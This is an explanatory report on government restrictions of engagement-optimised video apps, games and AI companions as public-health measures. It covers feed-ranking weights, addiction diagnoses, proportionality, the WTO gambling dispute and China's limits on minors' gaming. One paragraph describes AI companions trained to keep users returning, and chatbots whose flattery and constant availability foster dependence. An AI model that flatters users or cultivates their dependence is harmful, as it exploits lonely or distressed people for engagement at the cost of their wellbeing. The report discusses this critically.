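# State restrictions on foreign engagement-optimised AI products as public health policy

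## What is restricted, and what a health restriction has to show

Since about 2020 a growing number of governments have blocked or limited video apps, online games and chatbots, saying that this protects public health, especially children's. China allows minors about three hours of online gaming in an ordinary week. Pakistan blocked the shooting game PUBG in 2020, Italy's data protection authority acted against the companion app Replika in 2023, Albania shut off TikTok for a year in 2025, and since December 2025 Australia has kept under-16s from holding social media accounts. Most of the products belong to foreign companies, which makes the restrictions contentious, because restricting a foreign product can protect health, shield domestic competitors, silence speech that a government dislikes, or do all of these at once.

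The products are all engagement-optimised, meaning their makers design or train them to maximise the time, frequency or intensity of use. The health argument for restricting them rests on that design.

### How an engagement-optimised feed ranks videos

A feed such as TikTok's comes from a recommender system, software that chooses and orders what each user sees, usually by predicting what that user will watch or react to. The company may want advertising revenue or loyal customers, but neither goal determines which of several hundred videos to show one person at a given moment. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that platforms therefore use engagement, a score based only on the user's moment-to-moment behaviour, as a stand-in for these goals. The system first quickly narrows the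 available content to a few hundred candidates. A model then predicts the user's response to each, mostly from how similar users responded to similar posts, and the feed shows the candidates roughly in order of predicted engagement.

The best-known formula for that score is TikTok's, and it is five years old. Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, a New York Times column of December 2021, drew on a leaked internal document that explained the ranking to employees. Gizmodo reprinted the equation, which the company itself called highly simplified:

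score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

P is a predicted probability, and E is an estimate of viewing time. V is probably the value that the company sets on each action, according to *What Makes TikTok Tick*. Nobody outside TikTok has seen the values of V from that document.

X, formerly Twitter, released its own weights on 13 August 2026. They include 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for a copied link, −43.2 for a tap on "not interested" and −234 for a report, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found in the same code that each second of viewing counts for 0.004. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular viewer will take that action, not the number of likes or reports the post has already collected. Reports are more than a thousand times rarer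 than likes, so the penalty has to be very large to have any effect.

Suppose the system has to rank two videos for one user, a violin lesson and a street quarrel. The predictions below are invented, but the weights are X's from August 2026.

| Predicted response | Weight | Lesson: prediction | Lesson: points | Quarrel: prediction | Quarrel: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds watched | 0.004 | 20 | 0.080 | 45 | 0.180 |
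| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 | 3% | 0.150 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.4% | −0.173 |
| **Score** | | | **0.112** | | **0.177** |

The quarrel ranks first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it and four times as likely to reject it. Without the viewing time, the order flips: the lesson scores 0.032 and the quarrel falls just below zero. X's real score has about sixty terms, followed by adjustments such as one that keeps a single author from filling the feed, so the example shows the logic of the ranking, not what X would display. The weights also change. By early December 2026, the weight was 0.708 for a like and −55.72 for "not interested", according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release of the code. With those two changes alone, the quarrel would still lead, by 0.135 to 0.120.

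The company thus chooses how much weight to give watching and can change it, and a regulator could in principle address that choice without removing the app. When Twitter first published a formula, in 2023, Narayanan observed in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that it appeared to ignore whether people paused over a post. Narayanan approved, because a system that rewards involuntary attention amplifies whatever people cannot help staring at. By 2026 the platform, now called X, was counting the seconds people spent on a post. YouTube has ranked by expected watch time since 2012, after ranking by clicks had filled the site with misleading thumbnails. Meta (2026) describes watch time, likes and shares as the usual targets across the industry, and reports that asking users what they think of the videos can improve relevance. Narayanan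 argues that the big platforms are far more alike than different. If that is right, a health objection to one app's ranking applies to nearly all of them.

Games and chatbots also keep users engaged, but by other means. A studio can reward daily log-ins, run events that expire, and put players in teams that depend on their turning up. Some games also use AI to adapt play to the player's profile, which Musetti, Floros and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*, count among the causes of the industry's growth. An AI companion is a chatbot built to maintain a personal or emotional relationship with its user. It has no feed to rank, but it remembers, agrees and answers at any hour, and its developer can train it on whether users come back. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, link dependence on chatbots to users' loneliness and distress, and to the systems' flattery, human-like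 manner and constant availability. They see no economic reason for the companies to encourage anyone to log off.

### What "addiction" means

Officials who call these products addictive are using a clinical term, but of the three groups only games have a corresponding clinical definition. The World Health Organization (WHO) includes gaming disorder in the eleventh revision of its International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11), which member states adopted in 2019 and which took effect in 2022. According to WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a person with the disorder has impaired control over gaming, gives it growing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continues or escalates despite negative consequences. The pattern must also cause significant impairment in family life, education, work or another important area, and must normally have lasted at least twelve months.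 Long hours of play alone do not meet the definition. WHO adds that the disorder affects only a small proportion of players.

The American Psychiatric Association has been more cautious. Since 2013 its manual, the DSM-5, has listed "internet gaming disorder" only as a condition for further study, with a threshold of five out of nine criteria within a year. The criteria include withdrawal symptoms, a need for ever more playing time, lying about play, and playing to escape a bad mood, all of which the ICD-11 leaves out. Lying about play and playing to escape are common among keen players who have no disorder.

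Estimates of how many people have the disorder vary widely. *Overview of systematic reviews and meta-analyses on problematic video game use* (Nagata, Helmer and colleagues, 2026) covers 51 reviews and estimates that 6 to 10 per cent of adolescents and young adults worldwide are affected, on evidence of low to moderate certainty. One of those reviews, which covered all ages, found a prevalence of 3.05 per cent, or 1.96 per cent (confidence interval 0.19 to 17.12) when it included only studies with better samples. Even at 10 per cent, a rule that limits every minor's playing time would apply to nine young people without the disorder for each one who has it.

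Some researchers doubt that the disorder exists as a separate condition. Most clinicians supported the new category, while its opponents were mainly media psychologists, among academics, and the games industry. The objection most relevant to policy is about cause. In a study reviewed by Musetti and colleagues, Ferguson and colleagues modelled data from 3,034 adolescents in Singapore and concluded that problematic gaming followed from other conditions, notably mood disorders and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. On this account, heavy play would be a way of coping with low mood. Nagata and colleagues reply that psychiatric conditions very often occur together, that a coping habit can become a disorder, and that for some players the problem lasts and does real damage. Brain studies also show overlaps with gambling and substance use disorders, but their methods differ so much that their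 results are hard to pool.

If gaming is mainly a symptom of depression, a curfew on games removes the symptom and leaves the depression. But if gaming itself weakens self-control, reducing access should reduce cases, much as it does with alcohol.

Critics have also questioned the criteria. Floros and Mylona pointed out that WHO had taken all of them from gambling disorder without clear justification. Hong and colleagues followed diagnosed players for a year and found that the diagnosis had changed for 60.4 per cent of them, perhaps because the sample included many mild cases. However, an international panel of experts agreed on the validity of every ICD-11 criterion except the loss of interest in other pursuits. The evidence that some players are seriously impaired looks much firmer than the evidence for any particular estimate of how many there are.

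Neither manual has a corresponding diagnosis for social media. Gambling disorder is the only behavioural addiction with full status in the DSM-5-TR, the 2022 revision, according to *Is Social Media Misuse A Bad Habit or Harmful Addiction?*. After a lawyer told a jury that the American Psychiatric Association had decided social media addiction was "not a thing", the association said in a statement to Engadget that a condition missing from the manual may still exist (*Meta really wants you to believe social media addiction is not a thing*). In June 2026 Petros Levounis, a former president of the association, said in Psychiatric Times (2026) that the condition is not yet formally recognised but that early research may lead to recognition. Clinicians do have screening questionnaires, and the American Psychiatric Association (2026) lists several in its document on social media and youth. Even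 without a formal diagnosis, a California jury awarded 6 million dollars against Google and Meta on 25 March 2026 over the addictive qualities of their platforms, and both companies said they would appeal, according to Neuroscience News' *Is Social Media Addiction a Clinical Reality?*.

Chatbot addiction is even further from being a recognised diagnosis. Psychiatric Times' *Assessing and Treating Digital Behavioral Addictions* (2026) reported in May that AI reliance had been discussed as an emerging behavioural addiction at the association's annual meeting, but neither manual has an entry for it.

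A government that restricts a video app or an AI companion because it is "addictive" therefore has no diagnosis to cite. It can cite particular harms, such as lost sleep or self-harm, and show that the product contributes to them. Or it can invoke the precautionary principle, which permits action when scientists have identified a possible danger but cannot yet determine the risk with enough certainty. Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025), in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, use this principle to argue for regulating the whole attention economy. Their reasoning does not support singling out one company, because the uncertainty is about the design and applies to every company that uses it.

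### Four kinds of measure

The form of a restriction largely determines how much weight a health argument can bear.

Origin-based restrictions, such as ownership bans, apply to a product because of who owns it or where it comes from. One example is the 2024 US law that required TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app or lose access to the US market. Congress relied on national security to justify the law. The harm of compulsive viewing cannot be the main reason for such a law, because a sale satisfies it and the feed may rank videos exactly as before.

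A block on one named product, like Albania's on TikTok or Pakistan's on PUBG, fits a health purpose somewhat better, because an official can point to a particular app and a particular injury. Its weakness is that rival products stay available, so a teenager who loses TikTok can open Instagram or YouTube the same afternoon.

Australia's social media minimum age is an origin-neutral restriction, one that applies to every product with a given design or audience, whoever owns it. Nearly all of the burden falls on foreign firms, most of them American, but this alone is weak evidence of discrimination because Australia has no large social network of its own to favour. The law's definitions are better evidence. A user threshold or an exemption can spare local companies without naming them, and if the exempt services have the same design as the restricted ones, the rule is not neutral in practice.

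China's limits on minors' gaming apply to all providers, in a market that the state had already closed, or nearly closed, to foreigners. Foreign games need a local publisher and an official licence, and the big American platforms are blocked. The licensing and blocking are the trade barriers. The gaming limits cost Chinese companies money, so they would be an odd way to protect those companies from foreign competition. Censorship is a more difficult concern, because the state that sets the playing hours also decides what content is allowed.

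### The proportionality test

Each of these measures limits what people may see, say or play. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protect the freedom to receive information, and both list health among the aims for which a state may restrict it. Courts use a proportionality test to decide whether a restriction goes too far. The wording varies between courts, and some ask separately whether the measure can achieve its aim, but the test has essentially four steps.

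The restriction needs a basis in law that is precise enough for users and companies to foresee what it forbids. If a minister orders a block without the power to do so, the restriction fails this requirement, however harmful the app is. The restriction also needs a legitimate aim. Protecting children's health easily qualifies, so disputes are usually about whether health was the real aim.

Then the state must show that no milder measure would have been effective, and this is the step at which a total block is hardest to defend. Belgroun and colleagues sort the available remedies into informing, guiding and restricting, and apply all three to infinite scrolling, a feature that also figures in the European Union's case against TikTok's design. A government can make platforms warn users about the feature, require them to switch it off by default while letting users turn it on, or ban it, and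 the app stays available in every case. They favour a tax on the capture of attention. A milder measure counts only if it works, and they concede that information alone had a limited effect on smoking. The state need not try every milder measure first, but it needs reasons to think that the ones it skipped would have failed.

The last step requires a fair balance between the restriction's benefits and its burdens. A block burdens every user of the app, including shopkeepers who sell through it and adults who follow the news there. The benefits may be smaller than they appear, because users who leave the app do not necessarily spend less time on their phones.

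### Five questions

The test omits some relevant points, notably how the government treats domestic companies. Five questions cover what one would want to know.

1. *What harm did the government name?* "Addiction", "immorality" and "social harmony" are claims of very different kinds, and a harm that changes between the announcement and the court hearing deserves suspicion.
2. *Does the measure cover domestic products with the same design?* Trade lawyers call the underlying rule national treatment: a state must treat foreign services no less favourably than like domestic ones. A measure that claims an accepted aim such as health but in effect shields local suppliers is a disguised restriction on trade, an issue that the World Trade Organization confronted in its dispute over American bans on online gambling.
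3. *What evidence came first?* A study commissioned after the ban may be sound, but it cannot have been the reason for the ban.
4. *Did the government try or at least consider milder means?* Time limits, changes to defaults, age settings and changes to the ranking itself all belong on the list.
5. *What did anyone measure afterwards?* A fall in the restricted app's traffic is weak evidence of better health. Some users turn to substitution, moving to another product that may carry the same risk. Others turn to circumvention and go on using the restricted product through a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location, or through an adult's account. To know whether children are better off, somebody has to measure the children: their sleep, their moods, the hours they spend on all screens together, ideally before the restriction as well as after it.

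## The WTO dispute over United States bans on online gambling

The World Trade Organization (WTO) dispute that has come closest to judging a ban on an addictive online product began in March 2003. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of about 100,000 people, complained that American law shut its online betting firms out of the United States. The United States replied that remote gambling invited fraud and money laundering and endangered compulsive gamblers and minors. The two sides argued over whether a government may ban a habit-forming service from abroad while its own companies sell something similar at home.

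Antigua won, although the judges accepted most of the United States' claims about the harm. The WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals from WTO panels, explained its reasoning in its report, *United States* (2005).

### What the United States had promised

Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), each member sets out in a schedule which sectors it will open and on what terms. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body, explains that the duties on market access and national treatment apply only in those sectors. Antigua therefore had to show that the United States had promised to admit foreign gambling.

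The American schedule of services commitments included "Other recreational services (except sporting)". The United States argued that "sporting" covers gambling, so the exception excluded betting. The panel worked through thirteen dictionary definitions and disagreed. The Appellate Body thought this too mechanical, since some dictionaries do link the word to betting. It looked instead at the classification list that negotiators had used in the early 1990s, whose wording the United States had copied. The United Nations product codes behind that list put gambling under other recreational services, separate from sporting services. The United States had also written "None" in the column for limits on market access, which meant full access. It had probably opened its gambling market by mistake, since federal law had long banned much of the trade.

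Because of this promise, the United States was bound by Article XVI of the GATS, which prohibits quotas on suppliers in a fully opened sector. The dispute concerned three federal statutes. Under the best known, the Wire Act, anyone in the betting business who takes interstate or foreign bets on sport by wire faces up to two years in prison. The United States pointed out that none of the three statutes contained a number, but the Appellate Body held that a ban amounts to a quota of zero.

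Critics object that a ban on remote betting that applies equally to American and foreign firms is ordinary domestic regulation, which trade law should test only for discrimination. This disagreement matters greatly for app restrictions because, on the Appellate Body's reading, even a ban on a remote service that treats domestic and foreign firms alike breaches the agreement if the country has promised full access. The government then has to justify the ban under the agreement's exceptions.

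### Compulsive gambling as a question of public morals

Those exceptions are in Article XIV, and the United States relied chiefly on paragraph (a), which covers measures "necessary to protect public morals or to maintain public order". The panel took public morals to mean a community's or nation's standards of right and wrong conduct. A footnote sets a stricter test for public order, requiring a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society.

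The United States named five concerns about remote gambling: organised crime, money laundering, fraud, risks to young people and public health. On health, it argued that betting from home or the workplace creates additional risks. It made that argument in another part of its submissions and did not repeat it in its defence on morals. Antigua complained that the panel had built this part of the defence for the United States. The Appellate Body disagreed, because the United States had raised the point prominently and the panel was free to use it.

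The panel thus treated compulsive gambling as a matter of public morals and public order. It relied on congressional reports and testimony to establish the laws' purpose. Antigua appealed this point only on the ground that the panel had not properly applied the footnote, and the appeal judges rejected that argument too. A government that wants to restrict an app may therefore find it easier to show that its society disapproves of the product than to show that the product makes people ill.

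### Why the bans passed the necessity test

The harder requirement to meet is that the measure be "necessary". A panel must judge this for itself and is not bound by the government's account. It weighs the importance of the interest, the measure's contribution to protecting it and the damage to trade, and then compares the measure with possible alternatives. The Appellate Body places "necessary" much closer to "indispensable" than to "making a contribution".

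The rules on proof make the necessity test less severe than it sounds. The government must make an initial case that its measure is necessary, but it has to address a milder option only if the complaining country names one. It must then show that the option is not reasonably available. It can do so by showing that the option is theoretical, prohibitively expensive or technically very difficult, or that it would give less protection than the government has chosen. Under the proportionality test in human rights law, by contrast, the state has to explain why milder measures would have failed.

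The panel found a specific link between remote gambling and money laundering, fraud, compulsive gambling and under-age gambling, but no concrete evidence on organised crime. It stressed the speed and volume of remote betting, its near-anonymity, the ease of setting up a site and the isolation of the gambler. Apart from the ease of setting up a site, these concerns also apply to a teenager watching a video feed at night. Antigua objected that looking only at remote gambling left out a large part of the American industry. The Appellate Body saw nothing wrong with treating remote gambling separately, because its particular dangers may require different rules.

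The panel nevertheless ruled against the United States on necessity, because the United States had refused Antigua's invitation to negotiate. The Appellate Body reversed this ruling, reasoning that talks are a process with an uncertain outcome and so cannot be compared with a ban. Antigua had proposed no other measure that the panel considered a real alternative, so the bans passed the necessity test.

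The Appellate Body's basis for calling the ban necessary was fairly weak. It accepted that the laws "must contribute" to reducing the harms of remote gambling because they prohibited it outright. It did not require figures on whether Americans gambled less or how many had moved to legal casinos.

### The exemption for horse racing

A necessary measure can still fail the opening clause of Article XIV, the chapeau, which governs how a government applies the measure. The chapeau forbids "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where like conditions prevail" and disguised restrictions on trade. The United States' only defence under the chapeau was that it did not discriminate at all.

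Antigua replied that four American companies that took remote bets, Youbet.com, TVG, Capital OTB and Xpressbet.com, had not been prosecuted. An Antiguan operator who had modelled his business on Capital OTB had been convicted. The panel treated this as evidence against the United States, but the Appellate Body disagreed. It reasoned that five cases prove little unless one knows how many suppliers there are, whom the authorities usually prosecute and why they leave some alone.

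The Interstate Horseracing Act weakened the United States' defence of its bans. The statute's definition of a legal interstate bet includes one placed "via telephone or other electronic media", provided that both states involved allow it. On its face, an American firm could take an online bet on a race in another state, while an Antiguan firm that took the same bet would commit a crime. The United States replied that a later civil statute cannot silently repeal criminal laws. The panel was not persuaded, and the Appellate Body let its assessment stand because the United States bore the burden of proof and had not shown that the bans applied equally to American and foreign firms. The Appellate Body did not decide whether the Act really exempted American firms.

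The bans failed for that reason alone. The Appellate Body did not find that Congress had meant to protect American bookmakers, and it did not say whether the fault was discrimination or a disguised restriction. A government can therefore lose under the opening clause because of one exemption that it cannot explain. The United States could have argued that any discrimination was justified, as the Appellate Body noted, but it did not, so it remains open whether a good explanation would have saved the bans.

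### What Antigua gained

The US Trade Representative's office (USTR) announced in *U.S. Wins Victory on Key Issues in WTO Dispute on Internet Gambling* (2005) that the restrictions "can stand". This was partly true, because all the United States needed to do to comply was let Antiguan firms take remote bets on horse races or make clear that American firms could not take them either.

The United States did neither by the deadline of 3 April 2006. When Antigua brought the matter back, the United States did not claim to have changed anything and asked to argue its defence again, according to the American Society of International Law's *The WTO Gambling Dispute*. The panel refused in March 2007. The United States then began withdrawing its gambling commitment under Article XXI, which lets a member take back a commitment if it negotiates compensation with the countries affected.

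In December 2007 an arbitrator put Antigua's loss at 21 million US dollars a year, according to USTR's *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*. The award let Antigua seek permission to suspend American intellectual property rights up to that value, for instance by allowing American films to be sold without paying their owners, but it did not oblige the United States to pay. CARICOM, the organisation of Caribbean states, later published Antigua's announcement that the WTO had given permission. Antigua has kept pressing for a settlement instead. In January 2025 it said that "another generation" might be needed, according to the Jamaica Observer's *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute* (2025). Wilkinson (2026) reported in *U.S. refuses to pay tiny Antigua after losing case over internet gaming* that the United States was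 still refusing to pay in August 2026.

### The health exception and national treatment

The dispute did not test two provisions that matter for apps. One is Article XIV(b), in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, which covers measures "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health". The necessity requirement and the opening clause are the same as for morals, but the government must first show a danger to health, and it could cite a recognised diagnosis only for games. A cautious government would probably plead both the morals and health exceptions.

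A measure breaches Article XVII, the national treatment rule, if it "modifies the conditions of competition" in favour of domestic companies. Identical wording for foreign and domestic services is neither required nor sufficient, so a rule that never mentions nationality can still breach the article. However, a member need not make up for disadvantages that come simply from being foreign, such as an unfamiliar language. The panel did not rule on Antigua's Article XVII claim because it had already found a breach of market access, but it did use both sides' arguments on the claim when it considered the opening clause.

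### A foreign video app and its domestic twin

Suppose a government blocks a foreign short-video app because it is addictive to children, but a domestic app with the same endless feed, ranked the same way, stays online. The foreign app's home country complains.

A country challenging a ban on an engagement-optimised app would first have to find a relevant promise in the blocking country's schedule of services commitments. The standard classification list dates from 1991, before such apps existed, and a service can belong to only one of its categories. A video app might be an audiovisual service, a computer service or something else, and the blocking country may have opened one sector and kept another closed. If the app falls in a closed sector, the complaints about market access and national treatment fail. The main remaining duty is to treat all foreign countries alike, which applies with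 or without a promise and would matter if a similar app from a third country stayed online.

If the sector is open, national treatment is the strongest claim. The two apps compete for the same viewers, and the block shifts those viewers to the domestic company. A market access claim is less certain, because blocking one named supplier is not obviously a zero quota on the whole service.

The government would then turn to Article XIV. Protecting children would count as a vital interest, but the complaining country could argue that the block contributed little to it, because children could simply switch to the equivalent domestic app. The American bans were not open to this objection because they forbade a whole kind of service. The complaining country should also learn from Antigua and name an alternative, such as a nightly time limit for minors on both apps. The government would then have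 to explain why it could not adopt that alternative, or why it would protect children less well than blocking only one of the apps.

Even if the government succeeded there, the measure would probably fail under the opening clause because of the near-identical domestic product. The government's best reply would be that the cases differ, perhaps because the domestic company obeys local orders on children's accounts and the foreign one has ignored them. The United States never offered that kind of justification in the gambling dispute.

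The government could also end the discrimination by blocking both apps. This would be much harder to challenge under trade law, but it would leave users worse off and silence twice as many speakers. The national treatment rule is useful for exposing protectionism but is a poor tool against censorship, because a government can censor foreign and domestic speakers alike.

### Security, and an appeal court without judges

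A government may avoid the whole analysis by invoking security. Article XIV *bis* allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, in circumstances including war or another "emergency in international relations". It has no opening clause against disguised restrictions. In 2019, a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia ruled on the matching provision for goods and held that panels may still examine whether such an emergency exists. Ordinary concern about screen time would not qualify, but a government can link that concern to a hostile state.

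Enforcement is the larger weakness. The Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case and has had too few since December 2019, because the United States blocks new appointments. In September 2026 it stopped the selection process from starting for the hundredth time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. Members can still request panels, and on 24 November they considered a request for one over additional American duties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). But a government that loses before a panel can appeal to a body with no judges, which keeps the ruling from becoming binding. Some members, including the European Union, China, Australia and Pakistan, have agreed to settle appeals with one another by arbitration, but the United States and India have not.

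WTO reform does not look close. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) said the talks in October had produced many ideas but, so far, little prospect of agreement. The WTO's General Council made no decisions that month on reform or on the lapsed moratorium on customs duties for electronic commerce, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. The United States now contests other countries' platform rules by threatening tariffs. A company whose app a government has blocked usually has better prospects in a domestic court than through the WTO.

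## China's limits on minors' gaming and video time

A government can show that it restricts an addictive product for health reasons, and not to shield domestic companies, by restricting those companies too. China has done this with online games since 2007. Its limits on minors' playing time apply to every licensed game, and much of the burden of enforcing them fell on Tencent, a Chinese company and the world's largest games business. Researchers have studied the limits using records of billions of hours of play, school surveys, a national household survey and exam results. They found fairly good evidence that many minors played less, but almost none that minors became healthier or did better at school.

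### From lost points to three hours a week

The early rules made long sessions less rewarding but did not stop anyone from playing. In August 2005 the General Administration of Press and Publication, which then regulated games, announced an "anti-fatigue" system for online role-playing games. People had blamed these games for truancy and deaths from exhaustion. According to the South China Morning Post, a character's abilities would fall by half after three hours of continuous play and to the lowest level after five.

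In April 2007 the General Administration of Press and Publication (2007) and seven other bodies made an anti-addiction system for minors compulsory nationwide. Their notice expressly covered both Chinese and imported games, and new games could not get approval without the system. Players had to register their real names and identity card numbers so the software could tell who was under 18. Pew Research Center's *Online gaming in China* (2007) reported that teenagers would lose half their points after three hours and all of them after five. The law firm Harris Sliwoski says the identity checks applied to PC games. By 2019 about twice as many Chinese minors played on phones as on PCs, according to figures that the economist Zhejian Wang cites in the working version of *Restricting Video Games in China*.

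In October 2019 the National Press and Publication Administration, which had taken over the regulation of games, issued a notice that replaced the penalties with a cut-off. The notice also capped spending. Children under eight could not spend anything, those aged 8 to 15 could spend up to 200 yuan a month, and those aged 16 and 17 up to 400. Companies had to find out why minors became addicted and promptly change the content, functions or rules of any excessively addictive game. Companies that failed to comply could lose their licences.

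| In force from | Online play allowed to under-18s | Permitted hours | Most in an ordinary week |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2007 | No limit, but penalties in the game after 3 and 5 hours | Any | No maximum |
| November 2019 | 1.5 hours a day, 3 on public holidays | 08:00 to 22:00 | 10.5 hours |
| September 2021 | 1 hour on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays | 20:00 to 21:00 | 3 hours |

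Some accounts put the 2019 limit at 13.5 hours a week. Xiao (2021), in *People's Republic of China Legal Update*, reached that figure by counting weekends as holidays, although the notice allowed three hours only on statutory holidays. The 2021 limit cut the legal maximum by 78 per cent if weekends are counted as holidays, and by 71 per cent if they are not.

The regulator published the 2021 limit on 30 August, two days before it took effect. It also ended the one-hour trial that unregistered players had under the 2019 rules and required every online game to connect to the state's identity-checking system.

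### Parents' complaints and "spiritual opium"

Officials described the harm broadly each time. In 2007 they referred to moral education and a purer online environment as well as physical and mental health. In 2019 they added excessive spending. In its *Notice of the State Administration of Press, Publication, Radio and Television* (2021), the National Press and Publication Administration named harm to minors' "normal life, studies, and healthy development". It cited strong reactions from parents, but no study, no estimate of how many minors had gaming disorder and no assessment of the 2019 limit.

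Officials gave journalists similar explanations. In Xinhua's *China tightens measures to prevent online gaming addiction among minors* (2021), an official said that minors are still developing and have poor self-control, but that a limited amount of play is acceptable because some online games help them learn sports, programming or chess. Xiao reports that the regulator said many parents had found the 2019 limit too generous, and that it still allowed some play because some teachers and parents saw no harm in a moderate amount. Parents know a good deal about their own children, but the regulator could not learn from their complaints whether three hours a week was a better limit than ten.

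Politics also played a part. In March 2021 President Xi Jinping said that gaming and "other dirty and messy things online" could harm minors because they are psychologically immature, the South China Morning Post reported. In early August the *Economic Information Daily*, a newspaper run by the state news agency Xinhua, called online games "spiritual opium", according to the World Economic Forum's *What's behind China's video game restrictions?* (2021). In China the word recalls the drug trade that Britain forced on the country in the nineteenth century. The comparison was polemic, not a medical finding, but the new limit followed within four weeks. The regulator linked minors' health to "national rejuvenation", Xi's slogan for restoring China's strength, according to the World Economic Forum's *What are the new video gaming restrictions for young people in China?* (2021).

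China had tried milder means first. Besides the earlier systems, the regulator had checked more than 10,000 games in 2020 and disciplined over 50 companies, and in August 2021 Tencent imposed stricter limits than the 2019 rules required. But South Korea's experience gave the regulator some reason to doubt that tightening the hours again would help. South Korea had barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. since 2011, and a 2018 study that Xiao cites found that the ban had not reduced Internet use or lengthened sleep. The South Korean government announced the law's repeal less than a week before China's new limit. The Korean results could mean that a night curfew was too narrow and China was right to go further, or that teenagers get around time limits whatever the hours.

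### Borrowed accounts

Games enforce the limits by checking the identity behind an account, so a child who uses an adult's account can play at any hour. On the day of the announcement, a user of the social network Weibo predicted that children would log in as their parents.

Children can play on an account that a parent has deliberately handed over or forgotten to log out of. Soon after the limit began, strangers were also offering to rent out adult accounts for as little as 33 yuan (about 5 dollars) for two hours, according to The China Project's *After video game ban, Chinese kids turn to Douyin and livestreaming gamers* (2021). Tencent responded with lawsuits. Some companies scan players' faces at login and again during play, but the 2021 notice did not require this.

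Minors can also avoid the Chinese system altogether by changing an iPhone's App Store region to Hong Kong or North America, or by using a VPN to reach foreign servers, as Wang describes in *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming*, a study of the app market. The rules do not cover offline games, and many console games need no connection.

According to parents' and students' reports cited by Wang, about a third of minors had used a parent's account to get around the login. Gamma Data's *2024中国游戏产业未成年人保护报告* (2024), a report on protecting minors written with the industry association, listed careless handling of adults' identity details and weak control of devices at home among the remaining problems.

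### What happened to playing time

The largest evaluation found no reduction in heavy play. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) used anonymous records from Unity Technologies, whose software many studios use to build games. The records covered 7.04 billion hours of play in China, from 11 weeks before the 2019 limit to 11 weeks after it. The researchers counted a player profile as heavy in a given week if it logged more than four hours on each of six days. The share of heavy profiles rose from 0.77 per cent to 0.88 per cent.

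Zendle and colleagues did not conclude that the limit had backfired. Before seeing the data, they decided that only a doubling of the odds of heavy play would count as a meaningful change, and the odds rose by a factor of 1.14. Heavy play rose more over the same weeks in countries including Belgium, Poland and Sweden. A repeat of the analysis around September 2021 also showed no fall. Heavy play occurred in 0.44 per cent of profiles before the stricter limit and 0.59 per cent after it.

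The records did not include players' ages, which makes them weaker evidence than their quantity might suggest. The limit could have stopped all heavy play by minors without a detectable change in the overall rate. Tencent reported that minors accounted for 6.4 per cent of the time spent on its games in China in September 2020. If minors held the same share of Unity's profiles and were as likely as adults to play heavily, stopping all of them from doing so would have cut the overall rate of heavy play from 0.77 to about 0.72 per cent. That drop is smaller than the rise that Zendle and colleagues attributed to noise. Even if minors' share had been twice as large before the limit, the drop would have been only about 0.1 percentage points.

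The records also come mainly from small studios, which may have checked ages less strictly than Tencent did, and some young players may have moved to their games. Zendle and colleagues still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective, but their data are also compatible with a substantial fall in play among minors in the big companies' games.

In *Compliance and alternative behaviors of heavy gamers in adolescents*, Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,846 pupils in December 2021, three months after the stricter limit began. They recruited the pupils through teachers they knew, then selected the 430 who said they had played online games for at least two hours a day before the limit. Of these heavy players, 84.7 per cent said they complied, while 14 per cent had used a relative's identity and 3 per cent had rented an account. When they wanted to play and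 could not, 59 per cent watched short videos and 36 per cent played sport.

Zhou and colleagues asked pupils what they did when a game was unavailable, but not whether they watched more videos than before. Their survey therefore cannot establish their conclusion that the policy had increased short-video use.

Xiao (2025), in *Mainland China's 2021 restrictions on under-18s' video game time*, objected more sharply to the choice of pupils. Before the new limit took effect in 2021, the daily limit was already 1.5 hours, so pupils who played online for two hours on an ordinary day were breaking the rules. Xiao argued that Zhou and colleagues had studied rule-breakers without telling readers about any earlier rule, and that their findings should not be generalised.

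*High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents*, a reply by Zhou, Liao and colleagues (2025), widened the analysis to 2,715 pupils with an average age of 10.84. It reported 93.6 per cent compliance and a 28 per cent fall in average playing time, from 60.12 to 43.52 minutes a day. This deals with the objection about heavy players, but the two findings seem inconsistent, because 43.52 minutes a day is about five hours a week, well over the legal three. Some of that time may have gone to offline games, as the researchers acknowledge. Some pupils probably also evaded the limit without admitting it or misremembered how long they had played, and they had to recall the earlier figure months later.

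### What happened to study and health

Wang's study had the strongest design for judging whether the 2021 limit caused any change. It used the China Family Panel Studies, a national household survey that interviewed teenagers in 2020 and 2022. Wang compared the change among high school students under 18, whom the limit covered, with the change among students aged 18 and 19, whom it did not. If the pandemic or a popular new app affected both groups equally, the comparison removes its effect.

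In the working version, the minors' daily Internet use fell by about 56 minutes relative to the older students', from an average of 259 minutes. The share who played games fell by 10 to 11 percentage points, from 58 per cent. But Wang found no clear increase in study or exercise, no improvement in grades and no shift to short videos. The minors slept about three minutes less a night.

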